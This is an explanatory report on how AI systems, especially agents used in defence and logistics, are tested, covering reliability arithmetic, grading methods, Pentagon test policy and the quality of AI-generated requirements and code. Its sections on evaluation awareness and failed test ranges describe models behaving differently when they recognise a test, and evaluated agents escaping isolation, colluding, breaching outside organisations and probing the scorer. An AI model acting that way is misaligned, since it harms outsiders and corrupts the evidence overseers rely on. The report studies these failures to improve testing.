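Planning one morning's deliveries might take the dispatch agent 50 steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nothing ever repairs them, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore complete about 61% of 50-step mornings without an error, and about half of 69-step mornings. To complete 95% of 50-step mornings without an error, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step.

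In practice, errors are rarely independent. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 95% of mornings, but on the other 5% the weather service is down and it gets one step in five wrong. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, yet it gets through about 95% of mornings without an error.

Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely than the formula suggests. Testers who measured 99% probably gave each step a correct input, but in service each step starts from whatever the earlier ones produced. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one agent on the same software issue. The text was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and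 solved the problem. Neither word was a mistake, so a tester scoring the runs step by step would have found no error where they diverged.

Agents also repair some of their errors, for instance by reading an error message and trying again. If the agent or the dispatcher fixes 80% of errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of mornings end well. Some steps, such as launching a drone, can't be undone. The 61% figure is a useful warning about long tasks but a poor forecast for any particular agent, so testers have to run whole tasks and count how many succeed.

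### Scoring open-ended work

Counting requires someone or something to decide which schedules were good. Testers have three main options, and each has a different weakness.

Experienced dispatchers can judge whether a schedule makes sense and explain what is wrong with it, but they are slow and expensive. They may also disagree with each other, so testers should have them score some of the same schedules independently.

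Checking a system against rules takes few resources and gives the same result every time. A program can confirm that no drone exceeds its range, or that the agent checked the wind before every launch. Rules about the order of actions still work when the agent's wording varies from run to run. But rules cover only what someone thought to write down, and an agent may satisfy them without doing the job, as happens with coding tests.

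In model grading, a language model applies a written rubric to the record of what the agent did. The model can read thousands of runs that no expert has time to read. Richard and colleagues report mixed evidence on its accuracy. Graders that gathered their own evidence came close to human annotators on software tasks, but in the first benchmark of such graders with expert annotations, none performed well on every type of task. Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning changed the graders' verdicts. When researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, the graders' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider model graders better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

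A grader can seem accurate and still understate a decline in the agent's work. Suppose experts find that it passes 95% of good schedules and 30% of bad ones. If 90% of the agent's schedules are good, the grader passes 88.5%, which seems close enough to the true rate. If only 80% are good after an update, the grader passes 82%. The share of good schedules has fallen by ten points, but the score has fallen by only 6.5.

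Combining the three makes sense. Rules can enforce the hard limits, a model can sort the remaining runs, and experts can review the ones it flags. Experts also need to read a random sample of the runs the model passes, since otherwise nobody would discover what it misses.

### How many runs are enough?

Many published scores for agents come from a single attempt at each task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

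The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference testers want to detect. The standard formula for comparing two averages reproduces the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give:

*n* ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here *n* is the number of runs for each agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers 500 issues, so 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent.

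An average also conceals how consistent an agent is. Two other measures help:

- pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds;
- pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed.

If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, testers can estimate pass^*k* for that task as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10 has an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%. Its estimated pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the ten runs include at least one success.

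With the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). The pass@5 figure is relevant only if something can pick out the successful attempt. The dispatch agent gets one try each morning, so pass^5 is closer to what the company would experience over a working week.

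Those two numbers also show how much the tasks vary in difficulty for the agent. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving every issue, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some issues nearly every time and others almost never. Repeating a task measures consistency only on that task, so testers still need a wide range of tasks to learn how the agent handles unfamiliar work. They also need to reset the agent's memory to the same state before each run, or they will be testing a slightly different agent every time.

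Scores on individual tasks can vary far more between runs than averages over 500 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate business software, includes an expense-claim task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. This example shows that the variation can be severe but doesn't establish how common that is.

### What buyers want

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a test harness, which is software that runs a system through tests and records the results. The request, made jointly with the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness should include:

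- an interface to the models, an engine to run the tests, a scoring system and a reporting layer;
- continuous monitoring, with automatic testing of new models as they arrive;
- simulated stress and failing networks, under conditions that testers can reproduce;
- automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the system to find weaknesses;
- a way for experts to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

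It also has to work on classified networks with no outside connection.

ExecutiveGov reports that DIU also wants benchmarks that identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, set baselines using open models and resist gaming. Few existing benchmarks would meet these requirements. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, about 2% of benchmarking studies concern defence, and most of the defence benchmarks cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. One way to resist gaming is to keep the test data private. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the US standards institute NIST introduced a platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data.

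The request rightly covers all three levels, but its demand for neutrality will be difficult to meet. Peck, in Military Times, quotes DIU's condition that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Yet Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one ordinary scaffold and tied with it in another. A harness that puts every model in the same scaffold will favour the models that suit that scaffold. If vendors bring their own scaffolds, the comparison is fairer to them, but it no longer measures the model alone. DIU would do better to decide whether it is buying a model or a model with its scaffold, and report results for that.

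### Comparing a team with either alone

DIU also wants to know whether people working with AI achieve better mission outcomes than either achieves alone. To test this with the dispatch agent, testers could prepare a set of mornings as test cases and assign them at random to dispatchers working alone, the agent working alone, and dispatchers reviewing the agent's proposals. They would score all the schedules by the same criteria, without knowing which group produced them, and record time and workload. No dispatcher should see the same morning twice, because they could reuse what they learned the first time.

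A team can easily do worse than its AI. Suppose the agent's proposal is right on 90% of decisions. The dispatcher wrongly overrides a fraction *a* of the right proposals and successfully corrects a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. The team is then right on this share of decisions:

0.9(1 − *a*) + 0.1*b*

This exceeds 0.9 only if *b* is more than nine times *a*. A dispatcher who spoils 5% of the good proposals has to fix 45% of the bad ones to break even. If the agent improves to 99%, *b* must be more than 99 times *a*, which hardly anyone could manage.

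The formula counts every error equally, but a dispatcher who spoils a few delivery times may still be well worth having if they keep a flight out of a storm. Testers should therefore weight errors by their consequences. They can estimate *b* by planting known mistakes in the proposals. Richard and colleagues also recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why, because approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when operators stop paying attention.

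### When a model recognises a test

These measurements are accurate only if an agent behaves the same way in tests as in service. Language models can often tell when they are being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent recognises 60% of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails 5% of the time in other tests and in service. Testers would measure a failure rate of only 2%.

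*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. Each model received 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about where each came from. The score is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

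The measurement also has flaws. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in ratings came from which model wrote the real-use transcripts. Every model they tried rated conversations with one version of Claude as the most natural, so the scores partly reflect writing style. They propose a correction for this. The method also prompts models to consider the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether it is in a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering the original request.

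Researchers have also looked for signs that models are aware of being tested by training simple classifiers on the models' internal signals. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such classifiers respond overwhelmingly to the formatting typical of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts, so some apparent awareness may be recognition of a multiple-choice layout.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely, in some cases, to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Other results suggest a smaller effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%,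 and another in which awareness that models stated explicitly had little effect on their behaviour. Recognition can also bias results in either direction. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it, so counting these mentions gives only a minimum for how often models detect tests.

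Testers can reduce the risk by making tests resemble real work. The delivery company could replay real mornings, including misspelt customer messages, and compare how the agent behaves in the replay with how it behaves in service. Li and colleagues also rate how recognisable each benchmark is, so testers can see which ones to rebuild or discount.

### When the test range fails

A test range is a controlled environment where testers let a system act without affecting anyone outside. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in evaluation programmes in which models being tested for cyber skills reached real organisations. Richard and colleagues see these failures as a sign that even the developers of leading models have not solved the problem of evaluating them.

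OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

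The most important consequence of such failures is the harm to outsiders, but they also make the test results unreliable. Once an agent leaves the range, testers no longer know what conditions it acted under. If agents share information, 1,200 of them can't count as 1,200 independent trials. If they can find out how the scorer works, a high score may not reflect the skill it was meant to measure.

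Testers should therefore test the range itself. Before a capable agent enters the range, someone who didn't build it should try to get out of it, and should try again after every configuration change. Monitoring from outside the range can catch activity missing from the internal logs. Testers also need a way to stop every agent at once, and they should keep the scorer where the agents can't reach it.

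Cutting an agent off from the internet gives it a strong clue that it is being tested. Testers can simulate the missing services, but good simulations are expensive. For the dispatch agent, a fake weather service and a few dozen invented customers would probably be enough. An agent that normally works across the open internet is much harder to fool, and its testers may have to accept a less realistic test to keep other people safe.

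## How have testing rules and institutions changed since 2020?

Since 2020, official guidance has moved from describing AI testing as a check that a system passes once before delivery to describing it as work that continues for as long as the system exists. Governments have also pressed for new systems to reach users sooner, especially since 2025. Both trends are easiest to follow at the US Department of Defense, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the department carried out its policies.

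| Date | Change at the Pentagon | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | New acquisition policy with several pathways for buying weapons | Faster fielding |
| 2020–2022 | AI ethical principles, then six "responsible AI" tenets and a plan to apply them | Broader testing |
| March 2023 | White paper, *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* | Continuous testing |
| 2024 | Test frameworks from the Pentagon's AI office | Broader testing |
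| February 2025 | Guidebook on developmental testing of AI | Continuous testing |
| May 2025 | Order to shrink the operational test office | Lower cost, faster fielding |
| November 2025 | Memorandum on acquisition, which calls for less test oversight | Faster fielding |
| January 2026 | AI strategy | Faster fielding |
| September 2026 | Instruction on AI-written code | Rules for AI-written code |

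In principle the two trends are compatible, since a team that tests early should find faults while they are still easy to fix. The conflict is over who does the continuous testing and who has the authority to hold back a system that hasn't had it.

### From a gate to a continuum

Cody and Beling traced the shift from assessing models to assessing whole systems largely through the annual workshops that the Systems Engineering Research Center has run since 2020. The report on the sixth workshop (Systems Engineering Research Center, 2025) describes testing as continuous throughout a system's life. It also recommends that testers rely less on fixed performance scores and search for conditions that disprove a safety claim.

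Only 16% of those who registered in 2025 came from government or the military, so the report is weak evidence of official practice. The organisers also used Google's Gemini to generate part of the summary that contains these points.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) took a similar view in its 2024 test frameworks, which cover the AI model, its integration into a larger system, its use by human operators, and its performance in operations. A project that follows the frameworks has to plan for operators and missions from the start, even if it has only a model to test so far.

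The Department of Defense wrote its February 2025 guidebook to support the continuum that the 2023 white paper had proposed. Traditionally, testing began once the requirements and design were largely settled. Under the continuum, it begins as soon as someone identifies a mission need. In roughly the order in which a programme would meet them, the guidebook's main steps are:

1. Before anyone compares designs, ask whether enough relevant data exists, whether the vehicle or aircraft can supply the model's power and cooling, and whether people can work with the system as planned.
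2. Check that the requirements are testable, and that the score the developers want to raise is one that matters to the mission.
3. Verify the training and test data (correct labels, no tampering), then validate them (coverage of the intended mission and environment).
4. Measure average performance and worst-case performance separately.
5. Test the model inside the whole system and with its operators, including their means of switching it off.
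6. Review the developers' data cards and model cards, which record where the data came from, what the model is for and what its known weaknesses are.
7. Repeat the tests as the system changes, for the worst case as well as the average.

The second step is meant to prevent a common mistake in contracts. The guidebook's example is a machine-learned detector for chemical attacks. If the contract rewards only the share of attacks detected, training will push the detector to raise the alarm on weak evidence. If it sampled the air once a minute and gave a false alarm on 1% of clean samples, soldiers would hear about 14 false alarms a day, and many would soon stop putting on their masks when it sounded.

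The fourth step requires two methods. To measure average performance, testers can test a spread of conditions and interpolate between them. This can miss a learned model's abrupt failures, so to find the worst case the Department of Defense recommends an adversarial search, in which each result determines what to test next. Tools for this exist, but they need a simulator that the department has already accredited.

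Engineers can use runtime assurance, which pairs a model with a simpler, more dependable controller, to limit the damage from the model's worst behaviour. A decision module switches to the simpler controller whenever it detects that the model may be unreliable. On the delivery drone, the simpler controller might stop and hover. This would make the drone safer, but testers would also need to show that the module detects when the obstacle detector is unreliable, that it switches in time, that hovering is safe at that spot, and that the drone doesn't get stuck switching back and forth.

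Some gates remain despite the shift to a continuum. A Pentagon directive requires an autonomous weapon to pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. In the first, officials check the plans for testing under realistic conditions, and in the second they check that the testing was adequate.

### What the auditors found in December 2025

Programme managers can ignore most of the guidebook, because guidance is generally not binding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) therefore checked the department's binding policies for four practices GAO had seen at leading companies: testers help shape the acquisition strategy, testing proceeds in repeated cycles, testers use digital twins (virtual copies of the product), and users give feedback throughout.

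GAO found these practices mostly in the rules for software and urgent purchases, while the rules for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending largely lacked them. It also reviewed documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that any had implemented them. Officials in nearly half the programmes said they hadn't asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

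Almost three years after the white paper, GAO reported that the continuum was neither in policy nor adopted in practice across the department. The audit sampled only eight programmes and covered weapons in general, with or without AI. But GAO based its finding about policy on the rules, so that finding doesn't depend on the sample.

The auditors made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which called for the Navy to include agreements with users for continuing feedback in its test policy. The Navy replied that its policy already required programmes to consult fleet operators. Even where the department agreed, change may be slow. Officials said they couldn't require testers' input on acquisition strategies until another Pentagon office changed the acquisition policy.

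### The cut at the operational test office

By then the department had already reduced oversight of the final stage of testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that the armed services run under realistic conditions, and by law must approve the test plans for major weapons programmes. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

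The staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to the following totals.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense also gives 30 as the low point, but its starting figure is 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The cut was about two-thirds by GAO's table and three-quarters by Breaking Defense's. Cyber and space have since regained most of their posts, while land warfare has regained one of the 15 it lost.

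The office also shortened its list of programmes under oversight, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, it had nearly four programmes for each authorised post in January 2026, compared with about three before the staff cut. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The office also lost senior deputies whose rank had given it roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the services, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

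The people who warned about undocumented shortcomings have a stake in the office. They described a risk and did not count missed faults, though undocumented faults are hard to count.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025. In it, he told the CDAO to arrange for vendors' latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. Meeting that target will be a primary criterion in future model purchases. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute.

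Hegseth ordered the removal of "blockers to" data sharing, security authorisations, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the strategy, reads this as turning oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. The words "other policies" suggest that the order counts testing itself among the things that slow the department down, although a blocker to testing could also mean a long queue for a test range. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth repeated the ambiguity, treating "barriers to" testing as "operational risks". The effect on testing will depend more on which requirements the board waives than on the wording.

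The board can't waive the legal requirement for operational testing of major weapons. But it may be able to waive the two reviews of autonomous weapons, because they come from a departmental directive and the published memorandum doesn't exempt them from waivers.

Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. Detecting a one-point difference between two agents takes 18,000 attempts by each, or 600 a day, which an automated harness could manage. Experiments with commanders or other operators take longer to organise, so the department would often have replaced the model before the results were ready.

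The strategy also creates work for testers. Hegseth wants decisions about which AI projects to fund to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Software can count the users, but someone has to compare results with and without the system to find out whether it improved a mission.

### The responsible-AI audit of October 2026

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help projects apply the Pentagon's six tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring. At the September 2025 workshop, its head, Matthew Johnson, described ambitious plans, including tools that would let developers assemble assurance cases as they worked. Military Times (2026), citing a GAO audit published on October 14, reports that only three of the division's 10 authorised posts were filled by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 responsible-AI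 plan were incomplete.

The division's working council, where parts of the department share methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) cites inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as an example of a problem the council is meant to resolve. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

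GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives some of the answers:

- six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations;
- four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets;
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

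The first answer may not be bad news, since testing is partly meant to identify risks. The third is more worrying, because testing can't continue through a system's life if nobody has arranged to monitor it in service. However, ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

### Does testing slow the Pentagon down?

The best argument for speed is that delay also puts soldiers at risk. GAO reports that major programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability, and that each month of delay leaves troops relying on older, weaker equipment. The argument is stronger for AI, because a model that spends a year in testing may be obsolete by the time it passes.

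The counterargument is that testing usually reveals delays rather than causing them. GAO's December 2025 audit called testing a "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with optimistic plans, late tests show that the weapon doesn't work as promised, and the schedule slips. Skipping the test would leave the fault for troops to find. Pentagon officials made a similar point when they objected that GAO's draft unfairly blamed testing for delays. The department's written reply is from November 2025, two months before Hegseth's memorandum on blockers.

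Frequent updates increase the need for testing capacity. A weapon that never changes needs one main round of tests, while a system that gets a new model every month needs new evidence 12 times a year. Automation can do much of that work, but people have to build and maintain the automated tests and interpret the results. Commanders also need the findings so they can plan around weaknesses.

A fair objection to simply restoring the operational test office to its old size is that extra staff at the final stage of testing would mostly find the same faults just as late. GAO's main remedy is to bring testers in earlier, which depends on policy as well as staffing, since testers who have just been given extra programmes have less time to attend design meetings. The Pentagon cut posts first, when it could have adopted the continuum and then looked for posts it no longer needed.

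### Civil regulators and British defence

Aviation regulators have long examined how manufacturers write software as well as how it performs. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, code and tests, with more objectives where a failure would be more dangerous. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended this approach to machine learning in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The guidance introduced "learning assurance", under which developers show how they managed the data, trained the model and verified the installed version. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not more advanced automation. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications.

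The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI is easier to test because it stays the same until the manufacturer issues a new version. The Pentagon's 30-day target also leaves time to test each fixed version, but far less than aircraft certification usually takes.

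The EU's AI Act places the widest legal duties on AI developers, but its main testing duties have not yet taken effect. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, will have to manage data quality, document development, test against measures they set in advance and monitor the product after sale. The Act exempts military systems. The duties for the first group of systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Europe has also slowed its rules, though it kept the duties.

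NIST's July 2026 evaluation platform grades models on exclusive data. NIST is not a regulator, so a poor grade doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has made more of its AI policy binding. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a directive that staff must follow, covers a system from its requirements and data through to its use. On paper, this closes the kind of gap between guidance and policy that GAO found in Washington. British projects can still fall short in practice, as the Pentagon's experience with its own tenets suggests.

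### Rules for the product and rules for its making

These rules differ in how far they reach into the way a system was made.

| Rule or service | Binding? | What it covers in the product | What it covers in the making |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on operational testing | Yes, for major weapons | Performance in realistic conditions | Little |
| Pentagon guidebook | No | Model, system and operators | Data and training |
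| Pentagon AI strategy | Yes, within the department | Age and "objectivity" of models | Little |
| NIST evaluation platform | No | Model performance | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 | Accuracy, robustness and security | Data, documentation and quality management |
| British defence directive | Yes, within the ministry | Safety and reliability | Requirements, data and development |
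| DO-178C | In practice, for airborne software | Test results | Requirements, design, code and tests |

Most of the AI rules apply only when the product contains AI. The drone's landing controller contains none, even though coding agents wrote it. Under the guidebook, such programs go through ordinary software testing, and the AI Act would probably not treat the controller as an AI system. DO-178C, from 2011, would cover far more of how the controller was made if regulators applied it to delivery drones. Developers who use it have to trace each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it, whether people or AI wrote them.

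## How good are the requirements, designs and code that AI produces?

Tracing the landing controller's code to its requirements, as DO-178C specifies, can't show that the requirements are right. If a model made an error when drafting one of them, everything that people and agents build from it will contain that error.

Suppose the delivery company asks a model for the controller's requirements, and one of them reads: "The controller shall land the drone safely in winds up to 25 knots." The number is plausible, but nobody has measured the wind in customers' gardens. A coding agent writes a controller that corrects for drift up to that limit. A second agent writes tests at 5, 15 and 25 knots, and the controller passes them all. The figure now appears in the requirements, simulator settings, code, tests and operating manual. All five repeat the same guess, but they look like independent sources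 that agree. On a day with a forecast of 20 knots, a 35-knot gust between two houses tips the drone over as it lands.

The controller in this example passed verification. Engineers make the same mistake without AI, but a tester can learn something by asking a colleague where a number came from. If the tester asks a model, it may produce only a plausible justification.

### Requirements that read like an expert's

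Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, compared AI-generated requirements with experts' work. They took documents about Bulldog, a fictional armed ground robot that the US Defense Acquisition University uses to teach systems engineering, and divided them into 52 passages. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude a description of the robot and asked each model to write the passages itself.

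The researchers first measured how closely the generated text resembled the experts' text, using MAUVE, an algorithm that compares the statistical patterns of two bodies of text and gives a score from 0 (easily told apart) to 1 (identical). All three models scored almost 0 with open-ended prompts, but 0.91, 0.97 and 0.99 when the prompts also fixed the length of each answer. A length limit adds no engineering knowledge, so the jump shows that MAUVE is a poor measure of content. MAUVE also needs at least 50 passages, and preferably well over 100, so the 52 used here are barely enough.

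Two analysts then read the highest-scoring set, which came from Claude, alongside the experts' version. They found three recurring failures.

| Failure | The experts' text | The generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Premature requirements: a broad need becomes a detailed requirement too early | Comply with environmental laws and treaties | Operate from −20 to +60 °C, and in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog |
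| Unsubstantiated estimates: a number has no analysis behind it | A vehicle costs at most $600,000 | A vehicle costs at most $383 million |
| Overspecification: the text adds demands that are unnecessary or impossible to check | Detect mines with a probability above 95% | Mitigate the loss of "all protected items", from soldiers to infrastructure |

The price is the easiest of these to catch. In another passage, the same model put the cost of buying and running the whole fleet at $25 million or less, under a tenth of its price for one vehicle. The researchers ran each prompt separately, so the model generated each figure without access to the other, but a reviewer comparing the two passages would see the conflict.

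The temperature range is more dangerous because it is reasonable. A contractor can build to it and a test chamber can check it, so the programme might pay for electronics that survive 60 °C without knowing whether anyone will take the robot anywhere that hot. The drone's wind limit is the same kind of error. Reviewers can't detect such errors from the wording, so they have to ask for the measurement, standard or calculation behind each number.

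Topcu and colleagues provide good evidence that these failures happen. Their study is poor evidence of how often they happen now, because it covers one teaching case and newer models have replaced all three that it tested. The analysts also knew they were reading generated text. The comparison treats the experts' version as correct, but Bulldog was never built, so there is no real vehicle to check either set of numbers against. The temperature example is partly due to the prompt, which specified only a "very brief" attribute for "Environmental", a word that could refer to either pollution law or the weather.

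The researchers acknowledge that people also make these errors, and compare the models to novice systems engineers. This comparison is their judgment, as they did not give the task to any novices. It seems sensible to review the models' work as closely as a novice's, though reviewers can usually tell from a novice's document that they need to be careful, which may not be true of a model's.

### System models and chip designs

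After writing requirements, engineers often build a system model, a structured description of a product's parts, their connections and the requirements each part must meet. Topcu and colleagues tested only prose documents, not the structured entries that a modelling tool stores, so their scores don't show how well AI builds system models.

At this stage, software can more easily catch some errors, such as a requirement that no part satisfies, a connection with mismatched units, or a fleet that costs less than one vehicle. But a consistent system model can still contain the guessed 25-knot wind limit, and the guess may spread further than it would in prose. Engineers might use it to size the motors, which determine the battery, which in turn limits the weight of the parcel. Correcting the wind limit could then mean redesigning much of the aircraft.

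Errors in chips cost even more to correct, because fixing a mistake after a chip is made can require a new production run. Engineers describe a chip's logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like program code but specifies circuits. Language models can write Verilog, though early results were modest. In 2025, Nvidia researchers published a set of 783 chip-design problems. The best models they tried, which are now more than a year old, solved about a third of the code-generation problems on the first attempt.

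The best-known dispute over an AI-generated design concerns chip layout. Chip designers have to decide where a chip's large blocks, such as memory, go on the silicon. The positions affect the length of the wires, and therefore the chip's speed, power use and size. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI could, in under six hours, produce a layout that matched or beat human designers' work on all the key measures. The method used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Google used it for its own AI chips.

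In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published an independent evaluation. They rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and compared it with alternatives, including commercial software and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s. The older methods often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair because the San Diego team had skipped the stage in which the AI first learns from other chips, used much less computing power, stopped training too soon and tested outdated types of chip. The San Diego team said it could not reproduce that first stage because Google had not released the chip designs it had used for training.

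The two sides were partly answering different questions. Google's use of the layouts in working chips is good evidence that the layouts were usable, but it doesn't show that the method beats the alternatives. That would require a comparison on the same chips, with comparable computing budgets and a strong conventional baseline. A tester who has to approve a particular chip only needs to know that its layout is usable, which measuring the chip can show. The comparison matters to a company deciding whether to replace its layout team, but outsiders can't supply it while the training data remain private.

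### Code that passes its tests

Researchers usually measure generated code by running tests on it. SWE-bench Verified is the most cited test-based benchmark for work on whole projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had solved 97% of its tasks by September 1, 2026.

A score that high leaves little room to distinguish between systems, and faults in the benchmark may cause some of the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real projects can reject good solutions because the tests were written to check one specific change.

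Tests also miss much that matters to the people who maintain the code. Kadam cites a study in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. Even when it works, verbose code is harder to test because there is more to read and there are more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

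### Security flaws in working code

A program can pass ordinary tests of whether it does what its users want and still fail security tests, which check whether an attacker can misuse it. For example, the delivery company's server might accept orders correctly but also let a stranger redirect someone else's drone.

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write the server side of web applications. They set 392 tasks by requesting 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with exploits that security experts had prepared. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs most often, 60% of the time. For every model, at most 35% of programs both worked and withstood the attacks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

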